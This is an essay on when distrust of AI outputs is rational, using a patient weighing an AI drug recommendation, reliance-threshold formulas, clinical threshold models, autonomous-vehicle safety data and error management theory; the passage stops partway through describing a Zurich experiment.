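# When Distrust of AI Outputs Is Rational: Unequal Costs, Unknown Error Rates and Calibrated Trust

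## What it means to distrust an AI output

Distrust of AI outputs is wariness towards the answers, recommendations and decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce. It matters most where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine, law and driving, and people who distrust a system seldom know how often it is wrong. Some psychologists treat this distrust as a bias called algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human judge to an algorithm even after learning that the algorithm does at least as well, while its defenders consider it ordinary prudence. Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine is the kind of thing that anyone can trust.

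Suppose a routine check finds that a patient has an irregular heartbeat. Her clinic runs her records through an AI system, which outputs a recommendation that she start taking a blood thinner. The drug would lower her chance of a stroke but raise her chance of serious bleeding. She must decide whether to fill the prescription, and she does not know how often the system errs.

Many people already face something like this, usually with less supervision. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and that a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% call the information at least somewhat helpful. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because people who need to ask often can't tell whether a helpful answer is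 correct.

The patient does not know the system's *error rate*, the share of its outputs on a given kind of task that are wrong. The rate has to be specific to the task. To use invented numbers, the same system might be wrong in 1% of its answers about what a drug does and 10% of its answers about whether a particular person should take it, and an average over "medical questions" would hide the difference. Even the rate for the right kind of task would be an average over many cases, so she would still have to ask whether hers is typical.

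*Severity* is how much harm an error does if someone acts on it. A drug recommendation that overlooks a patient's old stomach ulcer could put her in hospital. One that is wrong only about the best time of day to take the tablet would probably do no harm.

Her *fallback* is what she does instead of relying on the AI. If it is an appointment with a cardiologist in three weeks, it has its own error rate and potential harm, because the cardiologist also makes mistakes and three weeks without the drug carry some risk of a stroke. Other people have worse fallbacks. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey of people who had recently used AI for health information. Among those earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. For someone who cannot pay, turning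 down the AI may mean getting no advice. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* records slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. This would be expected if people compare the AI with whatever else they can get, though the two groups surely differ in other ways.

The patient can rely on the recommendation, which means acting on it, whatever she feels or believes about the system. She can check it first, for example by asking a pharmacist whether the drug suits someone with her history. She can set it aside and leave the decision to the cardiologist. Or she can wait. Waiting is also a fallback, though people easily mistake it for not choosing, and her risk of a stroke continues while she waits.

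### Belief, act and attitude

If the patient leaves the prescription unfilled and says that she "didn't trust it", she could mean that she believed the output was probably wrong, that she decided not to act on it, or that she was wary of the system or its owner. These often go together, but any of them can occur alone.

A person can believe that an output is probably wrong and still act on it, without becoming wary of its source. Suppose the output also advises the patient to give up grapefruit while on the drug. She thinks this is probably a mistake, because she has read that the interaction affects other drugs and not hers. She gives up grapefruit anyway, since doing so is no trouble, and she thinks no worse of the system because she assumes it was built to be cautious.

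Someone can decide not to act on an output without the belief or the wariness. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the blood thinner is right for her and has no complaint against the system. If the cardiologist's office offers her an appointment tomorrow, she leaves the prescription unfilled for a day, because the drug can cause a bleed and a second opinion is worth the short delay. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, similarly argues that not relying on someone to collect one's mail does not amount to distrusting them. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, whose book is reviewed in Metapsychology's *How To Be Trustworthy*, also held that distrust is not simply the absence of trust.

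A person can also distrust an AI while believing its output and acting on it. Suppose the patient learns that the drug's manufacturer owns the AI. She becomes suspicious and checks the recommendation with the pharmacist and the cardiologist, who both agree with it. She now believes the output is correct and takes the drug, but she will be on her guard next time. Pritchard describes a similar case, in which a client's tax adviser is careless but has a boss who regularly audits the work. The client has good reason to rely on the adviser but no reason to trust him. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that an owner with conflicting interests may justify distrust even of a certified system.

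Surveys roughly show this gap between attitude and behaviour. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a poll in which 49% of US adults use chatbots and 59% distrust companies to manage AI responsibly. These shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults must do both. In West Health's survey, 34% of the people who had consulted AI about their health in the past month distrusted the information they got. But consulting AI doesn't necessarily mean relying on it, and the 14% of recent users who had skipped a visit to a provider because of what AI told them may well have trusted it. Figures from the health-policy organisation KFF show the gap more clearly. 77% of the public worry about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as do similar majorities of those who use AI for health information, yet 41% of people who have used AI for their health have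 uploaded such information.

*Distrust* is best used to mean the attitude of expecting failure or harm from a source and guarding against it. This is more than a lack of trust. A third of the recent users in West Health's survey, for example, neither trusted nor distrusted what they read.

### Trusting and relying

Whether anyone can have such attitudes towards a machine is disputed. The modern debate began in 1986, when Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* separated trust from mere reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* explains the distinction with a lecturer who starts to use a colleague's daily walk past the office at five minutes to noon as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague fails to appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no ground for complaint, having merely relied on the colleague's routine. If the colleague had promised to knock and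 then forgotten, the lecturer could feel betrayed, because that arrangement involved trust.

For Baier, trusting someone involves counting on their goodwill, and objects have none, so people can at most rely on them. Her wording in *Trust and Antitrust* was a little softer than that of the tradition that grew out of it. She wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later writers for ignoring the difference between being betrayed and being let down. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier described trust as belief, feeling and will all at once, which may be why "distrust" can so easily refer to any of the three.

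Philosophers dispute whether trust requires goodwill, even between people. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor purely for their professionalism, and other accounts replace goodwill with responsiveness or commitment. None of these alternatives obviously allows for trust in machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reviews the main accounts and concludes that AI can meet some of the conditions of trust, since people can have confidence in a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its failures. But it has no feelings towards its users and cannot bear responsibility, so it cannot betray them. Ryan criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines called for trustworthy AI, arguing that such language anthropomorphises the technology (treats it as if it were a person) and draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it.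 This doesn't mean people should distrust AI, because they can rely on it without either trusting or distrusting it.

Nguyen thinks the whole tradition looks at too narrow a range of cases. Climbers trust their ropes, and walkers trust the ground. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about its reliability, and this doesn't require goodwill. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes still relies on the ground, but tests every step. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners never to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners often have to cross them anyway, and the advice is to slow down and find something to hold. A patient who takes the blood thinner but has the pharmacist check each new recommendation is likewise relying on the AI without trusting it.

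The two views conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside interpersonal trust, and *Keep Trusting* proposes much the same division for AI, with two distinct notions that share a core. Whichever view is right, the patient still has to decide whether to fill the prescription, and what happens to her depends on whether the recommendation is correct, how bad an error would be and what her fallback is like. If Ryan is right, she should stop describing her choice as one about trusting the machine, but she can still be wary of the manufacturer, because a company is made up of people who can have motives and break promises. If Nguyen is right, she must also decide how much questioning to give up.

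Pritchard poses a more serious threat to the idea of rational reliance, arguing that generative AI (which composes text or images) is untrustworthy even as an object. A parachute might open 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, come close to failing on every jump. It would be statistically reliable but unsafe, since it could easily have failed. Pritchard thinks that generative AI is unsafe in this way as a source of information, however accurate it is, and that trusting it therefore does not give people knowledge.

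Even if this is true, the patient may not need knowledge to choose well. Two parachutes that each fail once in a hundred jumps are equally good bets for someone who has to jump, even if one of them often comes close to failing. The close calls still matter, because they are a reason to suspect that the parachute will fail more often in colder air or with older cloth. Likewise, the patient has reason to worry if small changes in her records would flip the recommendation, but that worry is about the error rate for patients like her.

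### Two senses of "rational"

A belief is rational when it fits the person's evidence, and an act is rational when it serves the person's aims, given what they believe. Weighing pros and cons, which Ryan classes as mere reliance, falls under rational action and depends on the person's beliefs.

The two can come apart. Suppose that the patient has seen a film about a murderous computer and concludes from it that medical AI is wrong half the time. The belief is a poor one. Given the belief, though, it is perfectly sensible of her to leave the prescription until the cardiologist has seen her, and anyone who wants to change her mind should start with the evidence and not with her decision. Now suppose instead that she has read a sound evaluation of the system on patients like her, accepts that it errs in 2% of cases, dreads a stroke above everything, has no doctor to turn to, and still refuses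 the drug. Here the belief is in order and the refusal works against her own aims. (Unless one of those aims is that a human being should make such decisions. A person who wants that and accepts the price has not made a mistake about the odds.)

Distrust as an attitude should meet both standards. It should fit what the person knows about the source, and it should be worth the time and attention that guarding against the source takes. Nguyen argues that limited beings have to leave most things unquestioned to get anything done. A patient who rechecks every reminder from a system that has served her well for years is probably wasting her effort, but checking a first recommendation for a risky drug may take only one phone call.

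Neither sense of the word requires a good outcome. The patient can decline for good reasons and have a stroke the following week. Her position is difficult because she has too little evidence to determine how likely the AI is to be wrong, but she has to act on some view of that likelihood anyway.

### How common wariness is

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% of U.S. adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 9% feel more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has barely changed since. But the question is very general, and someone who worries about losing a job to AI may not doubt its accuracy at all.

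The same Pew Research Center survey, run in June 2026, also asked about medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults are uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% are comfortable. Views depend heavily on the task, with 78% open to AI translating for a patient, most of them with a human doing a final review, and 46% wanting it to have no part in deciding insurance claims.

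Discomfort is also much more common than pessimism about results. Only 36% of adults expect the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment to make patients' health worse, so at least 24% are uncomfortable with AI in their own care but don't expect it to worsen patients' health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that even among adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, 21% use chatbots for their health.

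## The argument from unequal costs

The patient with the irregular heartbeat could leave her prescription unfilled because a wrong recommendation might put her in hospital with a bleed, while turning down a right one would cost her only three weeks of somewhat higher stroke risk. The same reasoning can support a refusal to rely on AI wherever mistakes are costly:

1. Acting on a wrong output costs more than rejecting a right one.
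2. The person does not know that the probability of error is low enough to make up for this difference.
3. People should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
4. The fallback is safer than relying on the AI.
5. Therefore the person should not rely on the output.

The argument doesn't depend on AI being wrong often. Someone could accept every premise and still think an output is 95% likely to be correct. How low the probability of error has to be to justify trust depends on how unequal the two costs are.

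### The reliance threshold

Let p be the probability that the output is wrong. L is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and B is the benefit forgone by rejecting a right one, both compared with what the other choice would have brought. Someone who relies on the output loses L with probability p, so the expected cost of relying is pL. Someone who rejects it gives up B whenever it was right, so the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p)B. Relying is cheaper when pL < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

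p < B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the *reliance threshold*, the probability of error above which relying on an output has a higher expected cost than rejecting it. If L = 99 and B = 1, the threshold is 1%. An output that is 98% likely to be correct has a 2% probability of error, so it should be rejected. Relying on it has an expected cost of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, compared with 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for rejecting it.

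Even a moderate difference in costs changes the threshold a lot. The threshold is 50% when the costs are equal and 10% when a wrong output costs nine times as much, but going from nine times to ninety-nine lowers it by only nine more points. McKay and Efferson (2010) derive a threshold of the same form in *The Subtleties of Error Management* and illustrate it with a winnower, a farm machine that blows chaff away from grain. If lost wheat costs more than leftover chaff, the farmer should turn the blower down, even though the machine will make more mistakes in total. The farmer can do this without any false beliefs about the grain, just as the patient can distrust an output without having a low opinion of the AI.

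Doctors have had this formula since the 1970s. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who considered a doctor unsure whether a patient has a disease. Treatment brings a net benefit B if the patient has the disease and a net harm H if not. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H). Replacing "the patient has the disease" with "the output is right" and H with L gives the reliance threshold, expressed as a minimum probability of being right. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added the option of a diagnostic test, which produced two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above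 the higher one, and tests first in between, much as the patient might check with her pharmacist.

Unequal costs can also favour acting on weak evidence. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lung lesion. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty about the lesion before starting chemotherapy.

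The formula never became common in clinical practice, partly because few people can put numbers on how bad each error would be. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability and working out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify treatment. In one example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her when she needs it is about 16 times as bad as treating her when she doesn't. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, and would wait. The heart patient could reason the same way. If she thinks the recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, she should rely on it unless following a wrong one would be more than nine times as bad for her as rejecting a right one. She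 may be able to make that comparison without choosing a unit for the harm of a bleed.

### Whether a wrong output costs more

Community health workers in rural India provide perhaps the best case for the first premise. Nearly a million women there work as Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), helping to care for mothers and babies, often with limited training and little supervision. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 ASHAs mock chatbot conversations in which half the answers were wrong, and asked whether they would follow the advice. On routine questions, such as when to vaccinate a baby against tuberculosis, the ASHAs followed 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they followed 62% of the wrong answers.

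The women accepted 90% of the chatbot's wrong answers to routine questions when it told stories about fellow ASHAs, compared with 9% when it spoke as the health department. These percentages are based on about 20 and 11 answers respectively, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

Wadhwa and colleagues think that over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) is the more serious mistake here. An ASHA who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, so her patients get the care they would have had without a chatbot. An ASHA who accepts a wrong one may give the wrong dose. If this is correct, an ASHA in the experiment who could not tell right answers from wrong ones should have followed none of them, because a 50% chance of error is above the threshold whenever L is greater than B. (A chatbot that anyone would deploy should do much better than 50%.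 The researchers needed plenty of wrong answers to see how the women handled them.)

Ordinary care is not always so safe, though. One ASHA told the researchers that her supervisor works a few kilometres away and that she rarely gets a phone signal, so when she has a question she must find another ASHA on her route or travel to the health centre. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, can threaten lives. A woman may therefore die if an ASHA ignores a chatbot's correct advice to refer her immediately.

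For some questions the two costs are equal. One wrong answer in the experiment was that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. An ASHA who accepts this leaves the child unvaccinated. If the chatbot instead correctly answers that the child can still have the vaccine, an ASHA who believes otherwise and rejects the answer also leaves the child unvaccinated. So L equals B, and the threshold is 50%.

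The first premise is true of many AI outputs but not all, because it depends on what the output recommends. Wrong advice to take a strong drug, or that there is no need to see a doctor, can do great harm. Following wrong advice to go to hospital usually leads to an unnecessary journey and some worry, while ignoring correct advice to go could be fatal. A person might reasonably reject the advice about the drug and follow the advice about the hospital, even if both came from the same system and were equally likely to be wrong.

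### Unknown odds and single decisions

Not knowing that the probability of error is below the threshold is different from having reason to think it is above it. Someone who has never seen figures for a system doesn't know whether its error rate is above or below 1%, and the rule about expected cost can't be applied without a probability. So the argument is incomplete unless the person's evidence suggests that the probability of error is too high, or there is a further rule for acting when the odds are unknown. The patient could equally say that she doesn't know her cardiologist's error rate.

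Minimising expected cost can be a reasonable goal even for a patient who will make the decision only once, and who would take little comfort from a good average over thousands of patients if she bled. She can build her own fears into L and B. Djulbegovic and colleagues do this by giving each patient a weight for how bad the harms of treatment are compared with those of the disease. A patient who dreads a bleed more than a stroke will have a larger L than one who feels the reverse, and both can still minimise expected cost.

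Her weights can even determine whether the recommendation is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients a year and prevents two thirds of strokes. By the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues use for similar choices, someone who minds bleeds and strokes equally should take it if her yearly stroke risk without it is above 2% ÷ ⅔ = 3%. Someone who minds a bleed twice as much as a stroke should take it only if her risk is above 6%. At a risk of 4.5%, advice to take the drug is right for the first person and wrong for the second. An AI that has every medical fact right could still give her bad advice if nobody has told it how much she minds each outcome.

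It is harder to say whether regret should count as a cost. The patient might blame herself for a bleed caused by a drug she took on an AI's recommendation, but not for a stroke that happened while she waited. Some later versions of the threshold model include regret because people care about it. She should at least ask herself whether she would really feel no regret after the stroke.

If L is large enough, the threshold falls below any error rate a system could achieve. The reasoning that might seem to rule out AI for every life-and-death decision would also rule out human experts.

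### The fallback makes mistakes too

Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a human expert 5% of the time, and that any mistake by either does the same amount of harm, S. Relying on the AI does 0.02S of harm on average, and relying on the expert does 0.05S. The AI is the better choice whether S is a wasted afternoon or a death, because raising the stakes makes mistakes by either one equally more harmful.

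This is the main objection to the argument from unequal costs, and it may seem to contradict the threshold of 1% worked out above. The two fit together once L and B take account of the expert's mistakes. Let q be the expert's error rate. If the AI's output is right, rejecting it exposes the person to the expert's mistakes, so B = qS. If the output is wrong, relying on it costs S, but the expert would have cost qS on average anyway, so L = (1 − q)S. (This assumes that the expert is equally likely to err in both cases. If not, L and B change, but the AI is still better whenever its overall error rate is lower.) The threshold is then

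B/(B + L) = qS/S = q.

The harm S cancels out, so when mistakes are equally severe and the fallback has no other drawbacks, the reliance threshold is the fallback's error rate. The earlier figures of L = 99 and B = 1 would fit an expert who errs 1% of the time and whose mistakes each cause a harm of 100. If the expert errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 5%, and an AI that errs 2% of the time is well below it.

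People can easily miss this if they compare a wrong output with a world in which nothing goes wrong. If the patient thinks only of the bleed the AI might cause, she will overestimate L. She should subtract the harm she could expect from the cardiologist, who might also prescribe the wrong drug.

The fallback usually takes money, effort or time as well. If these add up to d, relying on the AI is better when p is below q + d/S. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a similar choice between accepting an AI's answer and working the problem out, and shows that a person may rationally accept the answer even when they would be more accurate alone, because thinking takes effort. As S grows, d/S shrinks towards zero, so high stakes can justify paying and waiting for an expert, but only if the expert is more accurate than the AI.

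Experts can look at an AI's answer and overrule it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how well this works. If the AI is right on 98% of yes-or-no questions and the expert on 95%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 7% of questions, and the AI will be right in 72% of those cases. An expert who can't tell which answer is right in these cases, and tosses a coin, will be right on 96.5% of all questions, compared with 98% for always following the AI. If the expert is more accurate than the AI, accepting more of its advice can make the results worse.

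The objection assumes that the AI's mistakes and the expert's are equally severe. In this example, the AI would lose its advantage if its average error did more than two and a half times as much harm as the expert's. The objection also uses error rates that the patient does not have, so she cannot tell whether the AI or her cardiologist is safer. Unless she has grounds to think the cardiologist is safer, the harm a bleed could do is not enough reason to prefer the cardiologist's advice.

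### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Road safety shows how harmful a fallback can be. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and human error contributes to most crashes. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) examined how many American lives would be lost by waiting for automated vehicles to become nearly perfect. They compared allowing the vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

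Kalra and Groves ran their model on 500 possible futures, varying such things as how quickly people buy the vehicles, how quickly the vehicles improve and how much safer ordinary cars become. According to passages in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term in nearly all conditions, and more in the long term in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail:

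| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the vehicles drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The small initial safety advantage accounts for little of this difference. If vehicles that were 10% safer had driven every mile in 2016, they would have prevented about 3,700 deaths, or roughly 185,000 over fifty years at the same rate. Most of the 1.1 million lives saved come from later improvement, because the early vehicles become about 90% safer by 2035. This result depends on the model's assumption that vehicles improve faster the more they drive. If developers could improve them as quickly on test tracks and in simulations,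 waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

The study also assumes that the vehicles are 10% safer when they go on sale. A cautious buyer would doubt this, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a vehicle had reached a given level of safety. So the study is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but it doesn't address the suspicion that the car is worse than a human driver. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and thought that the right standard probably lies somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that this had no influence on the report.

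Neither future came about. The automation widely sold to American consumers is partial and needs an alert driver at all times. Driverless cars arrived as taxis in a few cities, and most of the evidence on their safety concerns one company, Waymo, which opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. It reports that over about 50 million miles the cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in overall crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

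Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and show 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company chose these comparisons, but the independent study's results also favor the driverless cars. Other companies do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, limits its conclusions to the cars it studied.

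In Phoenix, someone who takes an ordinary taxi because a Waymo might crash is probably choosing the more dangerous ride. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. Waymo's record also weakens one of RAND's assumptions, because its cars came close to the 75% standard without being sold to the public, although crash rates are not death rates and the cars drive only in selected areas.

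A system can perform well on average and still fail in a particular situation. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began examining whether a software update had kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, but a parent has reason to be wary of the cars at a bus stop even if they are safer than human drivers overall.

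### When there is no expert to ask

The asymmetry can reverse when the person has no expert to fall back on. Suppose that a man has a fever in a region with malaria, and an AI system recommends malaria tablets. If it is wrong, he pays for the tablets and puts up with their side effects, a loss we can set at 1. If a nearby clinic can test his blood this afternoon, rejecting a right recommendation only delays his treatment by a few hours, a loss of say 0.1. He should then take the tablets only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong is below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the nearest clinic is several days away, rejecting a right recommendation could kill him. Even if that loss is only 20, which seems low, the threshold for the same recommendation from the same system rises to 20/21, or about 95%, so he should take the tablets unless he is almost certain that the recommendation is wrong.

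A wrong recommendation might also distract him from the real cause of his fever. This matters more near the clinic, where a doctor could have found that cause. Far from any clinic, the cause would probably have gone untreated anyway, so he can't blame all of that harm on the AI. But if he reacts badly to the tablets there, nobody can help him, which makes L larger. The larger L hardly changes the answer if the tablets are mild and the disease is deadly, though it might if the drug has dangerous side effects.

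The people in West Health's survey who could not pay for a doctor's visit are in a similar position. They may still have other options, such as a free clinic, a pharmacist or a knowledgeable relative, and should compare the AI with the best of these.

### Who bears each cost

So far L and B have fallen on the person who decides, but they often fall on different people. Suppose a doctor is considering an AI's recommendation for a patient. For the patient, acting on a wrong recommendation would be four times as bad as rejecting a right one, so the threshold is 20%. The doctor also worries about being sued for following a machine, and expects no trouble for ignoring one. For the doctor, acting on a wrong recommendation is therefore 49 times as bad as rejecting a right one, and the threshold is 2%. If the probability of error is 10%, a doctor who rejects the recommendation for self-protection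 makes the worse choice for the patient.

Employers can produce the same effect. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who can keep her own answer or switch to an AI's, and whose evaluator may see which she chose. If the evaluator penalises reliance on AI, she will sometimes keep her own answer even when the AI's is more likely to be right, because the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy. If the evaluator rewards reliance, she will sometimes switch even when her own answer is more likely to be right. Either choice can be rational for her but bad for the people who depend on her work.

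Sometimes the person harmed by an AI's mistake doesn't decide whether to rely on the AI. When a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, the bank makes that choice, but a reliable borrower who is wrongly turned down bears the loss. *Humble Machines* argues that designers of such systems concentrate on the harm from trusting the wrong person and give too little weight to the less tangible harm of rejecting a trustworthy one. It attributes public distrust of AI to a well-founded fear of being wrongly rejected. An applicant with this fear can be right to distrust the system even if the bank profits from relying on it.

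A passenger's choice between a human driver and a driverless car also affects people outside the car. Waymo reports that its cars have had 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have had, so a passenger who insists on a human driver may be putting pedestrians at greater risk. Pedestrians have no say in that choice, including those who would rather not share the street with a driverless car.

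Regulators can identify the victims of approving automated cars but not the victims of delaying them. If an automated car kills someone, the victim is known and the family can sue. If a delay leads to more deaths, the victims die in ordinary crashes, and nobody can tell which of them an automated car would have saved. A regulator who expects blame only for the first kind of death has a reason to wait longer than the total number of deaths would justify.

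## Whether high stakes justify believing that the AI is less reliable

The argument from unequal costs is about what to do, and it does not justify believing that the system is less reliable. The harm a bleed would do is not evidence about how often the system errs, just as the size of a bet is not evidence about how often a coin comes up heads. So the patient would be mistaken to think that the system is probably wrong more often than its makers admit just because a bleed could kill her.

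Some evolutionary psychologists and philosophers disagree with this simple answer. The psychologists think that a mind that overestimates certain dangers can do better than one that judges them accurately, and the philosophers think that the stakes affect what a person should accept or can know.

### False alarms that pay

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. The animal loses 100 calories if it flees and 10,000 if it is attacked. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. This is the reliance threshold again, with fleeing in place of rejecting an output. When the probability is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms, yet an animal that stayed put would lose more calories on average. People similarly put up with a smoke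 detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because they want one that never misses a fire. Nesse uses the principle to explain why people often cough, vomit or panic when they are in no danger.

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, applied the same reasoning to human judgment. They proposed that if one kind of mistake was consistently worse for our ancestors than another, natural selection favoured minds biased towards the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes in total. The bias can be towards false alarms or towards misses. Engineers set fire alarms to give false alarms rather than miss fires, while scientists use statistical tests that miss some real effects because they usually consider a false discovery worse.

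One example from Haselton and Buss concerns distrust. They predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because a woman who wrongly believed that a man would stay might have to raise a child alone, while a woman who wrongly doubted him would lose less. They asked 217 students how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitment. Women averaged 4.52 and men 3.96. The difference fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the women were mistaken, since the men may have overestimated men's commitment.

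### Biased behaviour and biased belief

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". McKay and Efferson object that this confuses belief with behaviour. An animal that flees at a 1% chance of a lion behaves as if a lion were there, but it may judge the odds accurately. Its behaviour is biased in the sense that most of its mistakes are of one kind, but its belief is biased only if it differs systematically from that of an ideal Bayesian, who updates probabilities correctly on the evidence.

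For example, people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is fading. Haselton and Nettle explain this by noting that it is better to be ready for an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is even better to estimate the arrival time accurately and then get ready early. An accurate listener can be as cautious as a biased one, and can also adjust the safety margin when the object is harmless.

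So if people can form accurate beliefs, error management theory adds nothing to expected utility theory (the general version of minimising expected cost). McKay and Efferson think error management theory's new claim is about creatures that can't form accurate beliefs, perhaps because the brain would need too much energy. For them, a belief that is wrong in the safer direction may be better than one that is wrong at random.

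Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of error*, make the best case that humans are such creatures. People rarely know how likely or how serious their mistakes would be, and working this out is slow and difficult. A built-in exaggeration of the danger could produce roughly the right behaviour quickly and with little effort. Natural selection can also favour a crude solution over a better one because the crude one is easier to evolve from existing traits. Fox, in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people evolved an ability to bias their own beliefs and doubts, using their experience and what others have taught them. This might describe a patient who talks herself into suspicion.

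Even if all this is true, it would explain her suspicion without showing that her evidence supports it. The suspicion might not even be useful. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that suited our ancestors can cause damaging behaviour in modern conditions, and a patient who has an evaluation of the system and a week to think about it has few of the limitations that might make a biased belief helpful. She could say that she is jumpy and that being jumpy has often kept people safe, but this is not a reason to think that the system is wrong 10% of the time.

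An observer cannot tell how reliable a person thinks an AI is just from her refusal to follow its advice. McKay and Efferson show that a person may avoid a serious mistake because she thinks it is likely, because she thinks it would do great harm, or because she is more confident that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A researcher who sees people reject an AI's advice therefore needs to ask them how often they expect it to be wrong before concluding that they underestimate its reliability.

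The smoke detector principle can also mislead people who must make the same kind of choice repeatedly. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must keep eating to survive and decides again and again whether to flee. In many versions of the model, the animal should flee less readily when predators are more common, because each flight uses up its reserves and the predators will still be there next time. A health worker in rural India who travels to the health centre whenever she doubts a chatbot is in a similar position, since she can't spend that travel time with patients. This result depends on caution using up something that will be needed later, so it wouldn't apply to a single decision with an easy fallback.

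### Changing the costs in an experiment

In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), Efferson, McKay and Fehr tested how far unequal costs can change people's choices. In each round of their experiment at the University of Zurich, a die roll set the hidden state to red with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 2/3. Each participant saw a private signal that matched the state 60% of the time, then guessed the colour. In some sessions, either mistake cost 6 Swiss francs. In others, guessing blue when the state was red cost 12 francs, while the opposite mistake still cost 6.

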